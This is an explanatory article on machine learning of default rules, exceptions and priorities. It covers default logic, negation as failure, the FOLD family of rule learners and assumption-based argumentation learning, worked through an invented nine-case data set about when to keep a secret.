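# Learning default rules, exceptions and priorities from labeled examples

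## What defaults, exceptions and priorities are, and what learning them means

A default rule lets us draw its conclusion unless something defeats it. The textbook example is "Birds fly", which people still accept after learning that penguins don't. Much of law, medicine and everyday morality consists of rules like this. An exception is a condition under which a default rule does not apply, and it may have exceptions of its own. A priority is a ranking that determines which of two conflicting default rules, reasons or values prevails. A defeasible theory consists of default rules together with their exceptions, their priorities or both.

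Experts can write such a theory by hand, or a program can learn one from cases that people have already judged. Much of the work on learning these theories belongs to inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, argue that users can understand, verify and even edit such rules, whereas the output of a numerical optimization gives them little to inspect. Their claim is about rules in general, so researchers still have to measure whether a particular learned theory follows human judgments and stays short enough for anyone to check.

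### Reasoning by default

In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and default rules lack it. If we conclude that Tweety flies because birds normally fly, we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

Listing the exceptions in the rule does not solve the problem, as the computer scientist Raymond Reiter explained in 1978 in *On Reasoning by Default*. Suppose the rule says that every bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, not a fledgling and so on, and all we know about Tweety is that she is a bird. Before applying the rule, a theorem prover must prove that she is none of these exceptions. It has no facts to prove this from, so it cannot conclude that she flies. Reiter wanted inferences of the form "in the absence of any information to the contrary, assume", and he formalized them as steps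 that depend on *failing* to deduce something.

In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) built a full system, now known as default logic, on this idea. A default is written α : β / γ, where α is the premise, β the justification and γ the conclusion. Thomas and Vollmer (2010), in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*, explain that γ holds if α is derivable and β is consistent with what is already known. In their smallest example, the fact x and the default x : y / z together yield z, but z no longer follows if the fact "not y" is added.

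Programs that learn defaults mostly use a plainer notation, the logic program, in which "not p" counts as true when p cannot be derived. This is negation as failure. *FOLD-R++* (2021) gives the translation. The default "birds fly, if it is consistent to believe that they are not penguins" becomes:

```
fly(X) ← bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

The arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for any individual. *FOLD-R++* calls `bird(X)` the default part of the rule and `not penguin(X)` the exception part. Tweety now flies, because nothing in the program implies that she is a penguin.

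Negation as failure relies on the closed-world assumption, which presumes complete knowledge. Reiter illustrated this with an airline schedule. A traveler who finds no direct flight between two cities in the schedule concludes that there is none. If nobody knew whether Air Canada flew from Vancouver to Chicago, the missing entry would not justify that conclusion. A program that makes decisions about secrets relies on the same assumption when it treats an unrecorded danger as no danger, and its mistakes could do more harm than a traveler's.

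### The learning problem, with nine cases

Here is a small invented data set about when to keep a secret. "Confided" means someone told the secret in confidence, "danger" means keeping it puts somebody at risk, and "handled" means a responsible person is already dealing with that risk. The conclusion to be learned is *withhold*.

| Case | Confided | Danger | Handled | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
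| a, b, c, d | yes | | | withhold |
| e | yes | yes | yes | withhold |
| f, g | yes | yes | | do not withhold |
| h | | yes | yes | do not withhold |
| i | | | | do not withhold |

The conclusion should hold in cases a to e, the positive examples, but not in cases f to i, the negative examples. The background knowledge consists of the recorded features, such as `confided(a)` and `danger(f)`. In Shakerin and colleagues' general version of the task, the learner gets background knowledge, positive and negative examples, and a vocabulary for rules. It must find a theory that, together with the background knowledge, yields every positive example and none of the negative ones.

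A person looking at the table would probably say: keep a confidence, unless that leaves someone in danger, unless somebody is handling the danger. As a logic program:

```
withhold(X) ← confided(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) ← danger(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) ← handled(X).
```

`ab0` and `ab1` are abnormality predicates. They do not occur in the data, but are invented by the learner (or here, the person) to name the exceptions to a rule. `ab0` covers the cases that are abnormal for confidences, and `ab1` covers those that are abnormal for dangers.

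The program's output for a case is its answer set, a set of conclusions that the rules exactly support. To test whether a candidate set is an answer set, we remove every rule that contains "not p" for some p in the candidate, then delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The candidate is an answer set if the resulting program derives exactly the conclusions in it.

For case e, one candidate contains the case's three features plus `ab1` and `withhold`. Trimming the program against this candidate removes the rule for `ab0`, because that rule contains "not ab1", and deletes "not ab0" from the rule for `withhold`, leaving "withhold if confided". The trimmed program derives `ab1` from handled and `withhold` from confided, which gives back the candidate, so it passes. Another candidate contains the three features plus `ab0` alone. Trimming against it removes the `withhold` rule but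 keeps the rule for `ab1`. This candidate fails because the trimmed program derives `ab1`, which the candidate lacks.

The program has only one answer set because its negations form no loop. The facts determine `ab1`, `ab1` determines `ab0`, and `ab0` determines `withhold`. Logicians call such layered programs stratified, and *FOLD-R++* generates only stratified programs.

### The same theory as a ranking

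Someone else might describe the nine cases as a conflict. A confidence is a reason to withhold and a danger is a reason to disclose. Written without any ranking, that gives:

```
withhold(X) ← confided(X), not disclose(X).
disclose(X) ← danger(X), not withhold(X).
```

For case f, this program has two answer sets, one with `withhold` and one with `disclose`, because each rule, once applied, blocks the other. Thomas and Vollmer describe the same pattern in default logic, where n defaults can produce from zero to 2ⁿ rival sets of conclusions. A conclusion holds bravely if it is true in at least one answer set, and cautiously if it is true in every answer set. In case f, `withhold` holds bravely but not cautiously.

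This affects what counts as successful learning. In *ABA Learning via ASP*, De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2023) require that at least one acceptable set of conclusions exist, that every positive example hold cautiously, and that no negative example hold cautiously. By that standard, the two unranked rules pass on case f just by leaving it undecided, but fail on case e, which needs a definite answer.

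Priorities supply the answers. Three defaults are enough, from the weakest to the strongest:

- *Confidence rule:* confided supports withholding.
- *Danger rule:* danger supports disclosing, and outranks the confidence rule.
- *Handling rule:* confided together with handled supports withholding, and outranks both of the others.

The strongest rule that applies decides the case.

| Cases | Nested exceptions | Ranked defaults |
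|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | no `ab0`: withhold | only the confidence rule applies: withhold |
| e | `ab1` blocks `ab0`: withhold | all three apply, the handling rule wins: withhold |
| f, g | `ab0` holds: no conclusion | the danger rule beats the confidence rule: disclose |
| h | not confided: no conclusion | only the danger rule applies: disclose |
| i | not confided: no conclusion | no rule applies: no conclusion |

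Both theories yield *withhold* for a to e and for nothing else. They also give the same result for the three combinations of features that the table leaves out (danger alone, handled alone, and confided with handled but no danger), so they are equivalent with respect to withholding.

The ranking can be turned into exceptions mechanically. Each rule gets an exception that holds whenever a stronger rule for the opposite conclusion applies and is not itself defeated by an even stronger one. The danger rule overrides the confidence rule, so danger becomes the exception `ab0`. The handling rule overrides the danger rule, so confided together with handled becomes the exception `ab1`. Since `ab0` matters only in confided cases, "confided" can be dropped from `ab1`, which gives the three-line program above.

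Translating the exceptions back into a ranked theory requires a choice that the exceptions do not settle. The line for `ab0` could mean that danger is a reason to disclose, or that danger merely cancels the duty to keep a confidence and leaves the person free to speak or not. The ranked theory distinguishes these possibilities, recommending disclosure in case h and nothing in case i, while the nested exceptions treat both cases alike. The labels cannot show which treatment is right, because both cases are labeled "do not withhold".

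So a list of exceptions can hide something that a reader may want to see. Does danger outweigh a confidence? The ranked theory has a line for that. In the nested program the reader has to work it out from which abnormality sits inside which, and one further simplification removes even this trace:

```
withhold(X) ← confided(X), not danger(X).
withhold(X) ← confided(X), handled(X).
```

These two rules give the same verdicts again, and they are shorter. But nothing in them shows that danger ever competed with anything.

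The saving in length also depends on the example being small. *FOLD-TR* (2022) points out that a program usually needs many more rules once its abnormality predicates are fully expanded. For example, a default with ten exceptions, each a pair of conditions that must hold together, needs eleven rules with an abnormality predicate. Without one, each rule has to include the absence of one condition from every pair, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rules. *Logic programs with exceptions* similarly contrasts a notation that states exceptions explicitly, which it considers more natural, with an equivalent program that uses negation as failure and that standard logic programming methods can run.

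### Why the learner needs "not"

Much of the work in ILP has used Horn clauses, which are rules whose conditions are all positive. *Induction From Answer Sets in Nonmonotonic Logic Programs* (Sakama, 2005) identifies this as a limit on what the field could learn. In the nine cases, for example, no general rule with only positive conditions separates a, b, c and d from f and g. Case a's only feature is `confided`, which case f also has. A Horn rule that covers a without naming it can therefore require at most `confided`, so it also covers f.

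The learner can learn "withhold if confided", which is right in seven of the nine cases. It is wrong in the two where silence leaves someone in danger with nobody dealing with it. If the learner must avoid all mistakes, the best general rule available is "withhold if confided and handled", which covers only case e, so a, b, c and d must be listed by name. The list would not cover a tenth case in which someone simply confides a secret. Shakerin and colleagues describe the same choice for birds, where conventional ILP systems either list the ones that fly or cover them with little regard for the penguins they wrongly include.

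If the data recorded safety as a feature of its own, say `no_danger`, a Horn learner could learn the rule "withhold if confided and no danger" and get right all the cases it had failed on. But in every future case, someone would have to establish that there was no danger before the rule applied, which is the same problem as in the Tweety example.

Allowing "not" in rules does not guarantee a sensible theory. Shakerin and colleagues give FOIL, an older rule learner, two individuals that fly and two that don't, a penguin and a cat. FOIL learns that anything flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin. This rule fits all four examples, but it also implies that teapots fly. The rule they wanted is that birds fly unless they are penguins.

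De Angelis and colleagues warn of another way to meet the formal requirement without learning general rules, which they call "lazy" learning. In their courtroom example, the learner has to conclude that Mary and Bob are innocent, but not that David or John is. It can add three facts, that Bob is innocent and that David and John are guilty. It can also learn that people who were away are innocent, and that a defendant is guilty if a witness testifies against them, unless the witness is a liar. Both solutions satisfy the examples, but only the general rules help with new defendants.

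Even among general theories, more than one may fit the examples. The secret-keeping cases cover five of the eight possible combinations of three features, so theories that differ only on the other three combinations fit the labels equally well. How many examples it takes to rule out such theories is a separate problem.

### The first learners of exceptions

By the mid-1990s researchers had begun to treat exceptions as having patterns of their own. In the secret-keeping data, f and g both involve unhandled danger, so a learner can find a rule about them. If they had nothing in common, the learner would have more reason to treat them as noise.

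Dimopoulos and Kakas (1995) took an ordinary rule learner, treated the rules it produced as defaults, and ran the same learner again on the examples that contradicted them. They proved that the procedure converges in the limit to the target concept. Shakerin and colleagues describe the learned program as a hierarchy in which the order of the rules decides which applies first, which is close to the ranked form. The program uses classical negation, under which "not p" requires a proof that p is false, and not negation as failure.

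*Learning Extended Logic Programs* (Inoue and Kudoh, 1997) uses both kinds of negation. Its system, LELP, starts from general rules that cover the positive examples and specializes them into defaults. It then finds the exceptions among the negative examples and generalizes those into rules that cancel a default. Calling the same step recursively gives exceptions to exceptions, as in the nested program for secrets. When the positive and negative examples are nearly equal in number, LELP learns parallel defaults with opposite conclusions, or rules that leave the outcome open.

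Shakerin and colleagues object that such bottom-up methods, which build general rules from particular examples, scale poorly and cannot handle numeric features. Their own algorithm, FOLD, works top-down. It starts with the most general rule possible and narrows it, looking for exceptions only when narrowing stops helping.

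## The FOLD algorithms, which learn exceptions by swapping the examples

FOLD (First Order Learner of Default) learns the exceptions to a rule the same way it learns the rule. It first looks for a rule that covers the positive examples. If the rule still covers some negative examples, FOLD swaps the positive and negative labels and runs again. The rules it learns this time describe the exceptions, and swapping again lets it learn exceptions to those exceptions.

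### Building one rule

FOLD's method for building a single rule comes from FOIL, which Ross Quinlan published in 1990. FOIL starts from a rule without conditions ("always withhold") and adds conditions one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest information gain:

```
gain = t × [ log₂( p₁ / (p₁ + n₁) ) − log₂( p₀ / (p₀ + n₀) ) ]
```

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers before the new condition is added, and p₁ and n₁ are the numbers it covers afterwards. The factor t is the number of positives it covers both before and after. The bracket measures how much the condition raises the share of positives, and multiplying by t gives more weight to conditions that keep many of them. The gain is zero if the condition leaves the share unchanged or if the rule no longer covers any positives.

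FOIL also considers negated conditions from the start, which is how it came to conclude that anything flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin. FOLD allows only positive conditions in the default part of a rule. Its steps, as Shakerin and colleagues describe them, are:

1. Start with the rule that has no conditions.
2. Add the positive condition with the highest gain, and set aside the examples that the rule no longer covers. Repeat this as long as the rule covers a negative example and the best gain is above zero.
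3. If negatives remain but no condition has any gain, swap the two sets of examples and run the whole procedure on them. Attach the result to the rule as an exception, under a new name such as `ab0`.
4. If the swapped examples show no pattern either, or if no condition had any gain in the first place, list the remaining positives by name.
5. Remove the positives that the finished rule covers, bring back all the negatives, and return to step 1 until no positives are left.

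*FOLD-R++* restates the procedure and is a better starting point for an implementation than the original pseudo-code, which mistakenly reverses part of step 2 and discards the negative examples that the rule still covers.

### FOLD on the nine secrets

The secret-keeping data has five positive cases (a to e) and four negative ones (f to i). The condition `confided` covers all five positives and two negatives, f and g, so its gain is 5 × (log₂ 5/7 − log₂ 5/9), or about 1.81. The other two conditions lower the share of positives, with gains of −0.15 for `handled` and −1.15 for `danger`. FOLD therefore adds `confided`.

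The rule still covers two negatives, so FOLD looks for another condition. With `handled` added, the rule would cover one positive, case e, and no negatives. The gain is only 0.49, but that is above zero, so FOLD adds the condition. The rule is finished, and a, b, c and d are left for a second rule.

| Stage | Positives | Negatives | Best condition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule, start | 5 | 4 | confided | 1.81 |
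| First rule, after `confided` | 5 | 2 | handled | 0.49 |
| Second rule, start | 4 | 4 | confided | 1.66 |
| Second rule, after `confided` | 4 | 2 | none | 0 |
| Exceptions, after the swap | 2 | 4 | danger | 3.17 |

In the second rule, neither `danger` nor `handled` covers any of the four remaining positives, so FOLD swaps the examples. Cases f and g become the positives, and `danger` picks them out exactly. The result is:

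```
withhold(X) ← confided(X), handled(X).
withhold(X) ← confided(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) ← danger(X).
```

This is logically equivalent to the nested theory, in which handling cancels danger and danger cancels the confidence, but FOLD has flattened the nesting. Under the first rule, the secret in case e should be kept because someone told it in confidence and somebody is handling the matter, with no mention of danger.

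The same thing happens in an example that Shakerin and colleagues use to show that FOLD handles nested exceptions. Birds and planes fly, except for penguins and damaged planes, but super-penguins do fly. FOLD learns that birds fly unless they are penguins, and adds a separate rule that super-penguins fly. Six of the eleven individuals fly. `bird` covers four fliers and two non-fliers, for a gain of about 1.16. `superpenguin` covers only two fliers, but its gain is higher, about 1.75, because it covers no non-fliers. FOLD therefore gives super-penguins their own rule before it has built one for birds. In *FOLD-SE*, Wang and Gupta (2022) write the same knowledge in nested form, with super-penguins as abnormal penguins and penguins as abnormal birds.

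FOLD produces nested exceptions when it can't avoid them by adding a positive condition. On a standard mushroom data set, it learned that narrow gills indicate poison, with two kinds of exception, each of which has its own exceptions. Shakerin and colleagues consider this program simpler because it has four rules for "poisonous", where other ILP systems produce nine. But that count omits the five rules that define the exceptions, so the program also has nine rules altogether, although they contain fewer conditions in total.

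### One setting decides the shape

FOLD-R++, a 2021 successor, has a setting called the exception ratio that makes it start learning exceptions earlier. It stops adding conditions when the number of negatives still covered is at most this ratio, usually one half, times the number of positives, and it treats those negatives as exceptions. It also allows negated conditions in the default part and scores conditions with a version of information gain that accounts for the examples a condition excludes.

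On the nine cases, the algorithm again starts with `confided`, which covers five positives and two negatives, f and g. Two is less than half of five, so f and g go straight to the exception step, where `danger` covers both of them and also case e. One is exactly half of two, so e becomes an exception to the exception, described by `handled`. The output is identical to the nested program given earlier for these cases.

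With the ratio set to zero, the same algorithm returns the two flat rules that hide the conflict, "withhold if confided and no danger" and "withhold if confided and handled". Accuracy tests can't show which program is better, because the two agree on every possible case. The ratio determines whether a reader gets the more informative program, but *FOLD-R++* introduces it to save time and reduce the number of rules. On census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, a ratio of zero gave hundreds of rules after about ten minutes, and a ratio of 0.5 gave 13 rules in about ten seconds.

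### Exceptions and noise

Shakerin and colleagues prove that FOLD terminates on any finite set of examples, because each finished rule covers at least one remaining positive example and each swap passes on a smaller set of examples than the one before. They also prove that the learned theory covers no negative examples (soundness) and every positive one (completeness).

These two guarantees depend on step 4, and they cover only the training examples, not how well the theory does on new cases. FOLD would meet them even if we assigned the labels by tossing a coin, because it can always list cases by name.

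FOLD also uses the lists to separate noise from exceptions. *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2018), which extends FOLD to programs with several answer sets, states that exceptions, unlike noise, show a pattern that the learner can describe. In its illustration, a jet is added to the flying examples with no information except that it flies. FOLD keeps its rule about birds, classifies the jet as noise, and adds a line that lists this particular jet as flying.

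But jets do fly, so the label was correct and the data lacked a feature such as `aircraft`. Suppose we add a tenth case, j, to the secrets. Like case a, it has `confided` as its only feature, but its label is "do not withhold". FOLD learns the same rules as before and adds j to `ab0` by name. Perhaps somebody mislabeled it, or perhaps the person who confided the secret later said it was fine to tell people, and the table has no column for that. The algorithm can't distinguish these possibilities, so "noise" here means "not describable with the features provided". The list of named cases is still useful, since it shows a reviewer which ones need another look.

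FOLD can also miss a pattern that its features do describe. It greedily picks the best single condition at each step and never goes back, and Shakerin and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not be optimal. Suppose a journal sends a paper to a third reviewer if exactly one of the first two approves it. If all four combinations of verdicts are equally common, half of the papers that the first reviewer approved go to a third, and so do half of those that the first reviewer rejected. The same is true of the second reviewer, so each verdict alone has a gain of zero. FOLD therefore stops looking for conditions at the first step and lists every split decision by name, and more data of the same kind would only make the list longer. Two short rules would cover all of these papers, one for those that only the first reviewer approved and one for those that only the second approved.

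FOLD-R++ gets this example right because its scoring still lets it pick one reviewer, and it can then add "not approved by the other". It is still greedy, and *FOLD-R++* does not claim that it finds the best combination of conditions. The algorithm also drops the lists, so a leftover case that fits no rule stays misclassified. This keeps the program short but gives up both guarantees, and the reviewer has to compare predictions with labels to find the cases that FOLD would have listed.

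### From FOLD-R to FOLD-SE

The later versions mostly deal with larger and messier tables. FOLD-R, which appeared with FOLD in 2017, handles numeric features such as temperature. It sorts the values, tries a cut between each pair of neighbors and keeps the cut with the highest gain. On a small data set about when people play tennis, it learned that they play when it is overcast, and also when the temperature is at most 75, except on days that are rainy and windy or sunny with a humidity of 95 or more.

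Shakerin and colleagues compared FOLD-R with Aleph, a widely used ILP system, on ten data sets. The biggest difference was on a credit data set with 125 cases, where FOLD-R got 81% right and Aleph 53%. The program FOLD-R learned from that data set contained four rules with abnormality predicates. On two data sets where FOLD-R invented no such predicates, the two systems' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. This fits the idea that exceptions account for the improvement, but testing it directly would require running FOLD-R with exceptions switched off.

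FOLD-R was slow on large tables because it rechecked every example for each possible cut. FOLD-R++ counts the positives and negatives at each value once, then keeps running totals, known as prefix sums, that give the counts for any cut. With 30,000 people and 70 different ages, this replaces about two million checks with 30,000. On the census data, *FOLD-R++* reports 0.84 accuracy with about 17 rules in ten seconds. FOLD-R reached 0.77 with almost 600 rules, and a single run took four and a half days.

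*FOLD-RM* (Wang, Shakerin and Gupta, 2022) extends the method to more than two classes. It takes the most common label among the remaining examples, learns one rule for it, removes the examples that the rule covers and repeats. At prediction time, a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. In the paper's example, the first rule classifies mammals as living on land unless they are whales, and later rules classify fish and whales as living in the water. Another variant, FOLD-TR, learns to rank items.

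The order of the rules works as a priority, but a rule comes first because its label was common, not because anyone thinks it matters more. In data about secrets, the rule about serious danger could easily end up near the bottom just because such danger is rare, even though most people would say it outranks a promise.

FOLD-SE, also from 2022, aims for rule sets that stay small however large the table is. It makes two main changes. The first is a new score for conditions, which Wang and Gupta call Magic Gini Impurity. With TP and FP for the positives and negatives that a condition covers, and FN and TN for those it leaves out, the measure is:

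```
TP × FP / (TP + FP)²  +  TN × FN / (TN + FN)²
```

The measure is zero when the condition separates the two groups perfectly. Replacing information gain with this measure in FOLD-R++ cut the average number of rules from 17.5 to 8.3, with average accuracy unchanged at 0.88. It made almost no difference in ordinary decision trees, and Wang and Gupta leave the reason for further study.

The second change is a limit called the tail. FOLD-SE discards any rule that covers less than a set share of the training examples, 0.5% by default. The limit is meant to prevent programs like the nine-rule one that FOLD-R++ learned from the census data. On the test set, its first two rules covered 3,428 and 1,999 people, and the other seven covered three people in total. FOLD-SE uses only two rules, which predict that people earn at most $50,000 if they are not married and have capital gains of at most $6,849,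 or if they are married, have capital gains of at most $5,013 and score at most 12 on the education scale.

Exceptions have to pass the same limit. Suppose the limit is 50 cases, and half of 10,000 training cases involve something told in confidence. In 40 of these, somebody is in danger and nobody is dealing with it. FOLD-SE would learn "withhold if confided", find the danger exception and discard it. Its theory would be right in 99.6% of cases but wrong in all 40 where silence is dangerous. Lowering the limit would keep the exception, but it would also let in accidental patterns that cover equally few cases. The limit depends only on how many examples an exception covers, although people often care about an exception because of what happens if it is ignored.

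### How the versions compare

Wang and Gupta compared FOLD-R++ and FOLD-SE with the established methods RIPPER, a 1995 rule learner without nested exceptions, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees into a model that is accurate but hard to read. Each cell gives accuracy, number of rules and training time, averaged over ten splits of the data.

| Data set (rows) | RIPPER | FOLD-R++ | FOLD-SE | XGBoost |
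|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (32,561) | 0.71; 41 rules; 63 s | 0.84; 17 rules; 2.5 s | 0.84; 2 rules; 1.7 s | 0.87; 425 s |
| Rain in Australia (145,460) | 0.63; 180 rules; 3,118 s | 0.79; 48 rules; 26 s | 0.82; 2.5 rules; 10 s | 0.84; 385 s |
| EEG (14,980) | 0.55; 43 rules; 13 s | 0.72; 69 rules; 2.7 s | 0.67; 5 rules; 1.2 s | 0.64; 46 s |
| Credit approval (690) | 0.89; 10 rules; 0.9 s | 0.83; 10 rules; 0.1 s | 0.85; 2.4 rules; under 0.1 s | 0.85; 0.7 s |
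| Cars (1,728) | 0.99; 14 rules; 0.4 s | 0.96; 12 rules; under 0.1 s | 0.96; 7 rules; under 0.1 s | 1.00; 0.2 s |

These results are from 2022 and used XGBoost with simple settings. A handful of rules came within a few points of a much larger model on some big tables, and RIPPER did well on some small ones. The labels are mostly facts, such as tomorrow's rain or a person's income, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would follow moral or legal judgments.

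A small rule set can miss patterns in the data. In the same experiments, a decision tree with about 1,140 nodes scored 0.85 on the EEG data, while FOLD-SE scored 0.67 with five rules containing 12 conditions in total. Small rule sets also often seem to lack the exceptions that FOLD was built to find. The two census rules are easy to read but contain no exceptions, and the same is true of the two rules that Wang and Gupta print for rain in Australia.

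Wang and Gupta also say that FOLD-SE's rules hardly change when the training data changes a little, and that earlier rule learners lack this stability. This was true on the census data, where the ten splits gave nearly identical rules. On a heart disease data set with 270 patients, however, the number of rules averaged 4.0 with a standard deviation of 3.0. Collections of human judgments are often closer in size to the heart disease data than to the census data.

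Some of FOLD-RM's early advantages over XGBoost disappeared in later results. Wang and colleagues reported 0.91 for FOLD-RM and only 0.29 for XGBoost on a data set of dry beans, and 1.00 against 0.51 on one about weightlifting. In the later paper by Wang and Gupta, XGBoost scores 0.93 and 1.00 on the same two data sets, so its earlier scores were probably faulty. FOLD-RM scored far below XGBoost on a yeast data set (0.08 against 0.45) and on another called Avila (0.33 against 1.00).

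Accuracy can also overstate how well a program performs when one label dominates. On a survey of heroin use, both FOLD-RM and XGBoost scored 0.84. But 1,605 of the 1,885 respondents have the same label, so always predicting that label would score 0.85.

### Newer comparisons and hybrids

Murthy, Sebastian and colleagues, including Wang and Gupta, compared the two algorithms again in *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025). For two-class problems they mostly used the sample data that comes with FOLD-R++, and the results were mixed. FOLD-SE matched FOLD-R++ on the census data with two rules instead of 13 and beat it on sonar signals by 88.1% to 71.4%, but lost on autism screening by 84.4% to 93.6%. It was also slower on eight of the ten data sets with reported times, which contradicts the 2022 results. However, the timings mean little because FOLD-R++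 ran on a laptop and FOLD-SE through a web tool.

Murthy and colleagues report that FOLD-SE beat XGBoost on six of seven data sets and tied on the other, with a perfect score on five. These scores look too good. FOLD-SE gets 99.23% on dry beans, where its own developers had measured 0.90, and 100% on a glass data set where FOLD-RM had scored 0.63. The team added an ID column before uploading the tables. If the rows were grouped by class and the tool treated the ID as a feature, a rule could have predicted the label from the row number. That is only a guess, but somebody should rule it out before relying on the scores. The speed comparison is also uneven, since XGBoost's times appear to include a search for its best settings.

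Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, keep the opaque classifier and use FOLD-R++ rules as a backup. They use the classifier's prediction when its confidence is above 0.6 and the rules' prediction otherwise. They tested this with four kinds of classifier on five medical data sets, using ten random splits for each combination.

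The rules helped most where the classifier was weak. A support vector machine improved from 72.6% to 94.0% on autism screening and from 57.1% to 87.5% on a protein data set. But FOLD-R++ alone scored 93.4% and 95.2% on these data sets, so most of the improvement came from replacing a poor model with a better one. Random forests, which were already strong, got significantly worse on two data sets because the rules overrode correct predictions.

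The hybrid's explanations can also contradict its predictions. In one breast cancer case, the neural network correctly predicted a malignant tumor with high confidence, so the system kept its answer, but the rules pointed to a benign tumor. The printed explanation would have supported the wrong diagnosis. Wielinga and Heyninck also found that the learned rules varied between data splits, and they warn that heavy use of exceptions can overfit the training data. They leave it to future work to have medical experts judge whether the rules make sense.

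## Learning argumentation frameworks from examples

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) represents a default rule as an argument that depends on an assumption, and an exception as an argument against that assumption. *Learning Assumption-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Proietti and Toni, 2023) introduced ABA Learning, a method for learning these frameworks from labeled examples. The method generalizes the examples one at a time and adds an assumption whenever a generalization covers examples it shouldn't. Related methods use the labeled examples themselves as arguments instead of learning rules.

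### Assumptions, contraries and attacks

An ABA framework has four parts:

- a *language*, which is the set of available sentences, such as `danger(f)` and `withhold(f)`
- *rules*, which derive one sentence from others
- *assumptions*, which are sentences we accept until something proves their contrary
- *contraries*, one for each assumption, which are the sentences that defeat them

Here is the nested theory about secrets as an ABA framework. `alpha` and `beta` are assumptions, and `c_alpha` and `c_beta` are their contraries.

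```
withhold(X) ← confided(X), alpha(X).
c_alpha(X) ← danger(X), beta(X).
c_beta(X) ← handled(X).
```

We can read `alpha(X)` as "X is a normal confidence" and `beta(X)` as "X is a normal danger".

An argument is a derivation of a claim from rules and assumptions. One argument attacks another if it proves the contrary of an assumption the other uses. In case f, the argument for `withhold(f)` uses `alpha(f)`. The danger, together with `beta(f)`, gives an argument for `c_alpha(f)`, which attacks the argument for withholding. Case e contains the same attack, but `handled(e)` also gives an argument for `c_beta(e)`, which attacks the argument from danger. Nothing can attack this last argument, because it uses no assumptions.

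A stable extension is a set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together attack every argument outside the set. For case e, the stable extension contains the arguments for `c_beta(e)`, `alpha(e)` and `withhold(e)`, plus the recorded facts. The argument for `c_beta(e)` attacks the two arguments left out, which are the assumption `beta(e)` and the derivation of `c_alpha(e)` from it. In *A Unifying Framework for Learning Argumentation Semantics*, Mileva, Bikakis and colleagues (2023) learned several other standards of acceptance from examples of accepted and rejected arguments.

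Stable extensions of frameworks like this one correspond to answer sets. If we replace `alpha` with "not `c_alpha`" and `beta` with "not `c_beta`", we get the nested program from before, with `c_alpha` in place of `ab0` and `c_beta` in place of `ab1`. So for these nine cases, ABA is only a different notation. The differences are in how the program learns the theory and how it can handle conflicts that have no single answer.

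### The nine cases, one transformation at a time

ABA Learning builds the theory by applying a few transformations, listed here in the order that De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2024) use in *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP*.

1. *Rote learning* adds a fact about a single case. The background knowledge has no rule for withholding, so the program adds `withhold(a)`, `withhold(b)` and so on up to `withhold(e)`. These five facts already fit the examples, but they only list cases by name.
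2. *Folding* replaces a name with a feature. The program writes the fact about a as "withhold X if X = a". Since a is a confided case, it can replace "X = a" with `confided(X)`. The new rule, "withhold if confided", wrongly covers f and g.
3. *Assumption introduction* makes the rule defeasible by adding `alpha(X)` to its conditions.
4. *Learning the contrary* uses rote learning again, this time to add `c_alpha(f)` and `c_alpha(g)`. These facts are the exceptions.
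5. *Fact subsumption* removes any fact that the examples no longer need. The rule now covers b, c, d and e, so their four facts disappear.

The program then treats the exceptions the way it treated the original cases:

| Fact to generalize | Rule after folding | Cases it gets wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `withhold(a)` | withhold if confided | f, g | add `alpha`, with `c_alpha(f)` and `c_alpha(g)` |
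| `c_alpha(f)` | `c_alpha` if danger | e | add `beta`, with `c_beta(e)` |
| `c_beta(e)` | `c_beta` if handled | none | none |

The fact `c_alpha(g)` disappears along the way, since the rule about danger covers g as well. What remains is the three-line framework above.

Each assumption lets us add an exception later. For example, if the person who confided a secret sometimes releases others from keeping it, we can add the line "`c_alpha(X)` if `released(X)`" without changing the existing rules. The rule for `c_beta` has no assumption, because `handled` caused no mistakes in the nine cases. If we later find a case in which the responsible person does nothing, that rule will need one. ABA Learning never edits its background rules, so a second round of learning that took these three rules as background would have to work around the faulty one. De Angelis and colleagues suggest giving every background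 rule an assumption in advance, but leave this for future work.

An assumption can also concern a pair of individuals. In De Angelis and colleagues' courtroom example, the rule about testimony depends on an assumption about one defendant and one witness. Alex, a witness against Mary, is a liar, which defeats the assumption for that pair, but the rule would still apply to an honest witness's testimony against her.

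Proietti and Toni treat exceptions as undercutting attacks, which only remove the support for a conclusion. Earlier argumentation-based learners treated them as rebuttals, which support the opposite conclusion. ABA Learning therefore always represents danger as canceling the duty to keep a confidence, never as a reason to disclose. Because the method dictates this representation, it isn't evidence of what the people who judged the cases think.

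The result also depends on which fact the program folds first and which feature it uses. If it starts with case e and folds on `handled`, it can end up with five rules that also fit all nine labels. One of them withholds any secret that somebody is handling, confided or not, unless there is danger. De Angelis and colleagues call this freedom of choice the most critical issue for their implementation. In 2023 they limited the number of alternatives the program tried and proposed information gain, the measure FOLD uses, as a possible guide. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni return to the problem in *Greedy ABA Learning for Case-Based Reasoning*, describing ABA Learning as typically highly nondeterministic.

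### Conflicts with two acceptable resolutions

The last step for the secrets could also have gone differently. Case e is a confided case, so the program may fold `c_beta(e)` on `confided`. The resulting rule, "`c_beta` if confided", is too general because it cancels the danger exception for f and g. The program therefore needs an assumption, and the 2024 algorithm reuses an existing one if it already accompanies the same conditions. `alpha` already accompanies `confided`, which gives:

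```
withhold(X) ← confided(X), alpha(X).
c_alpha(X) ← danger(X), beta(X).
c_beta(X) ← confided(X), alpha(X).
```

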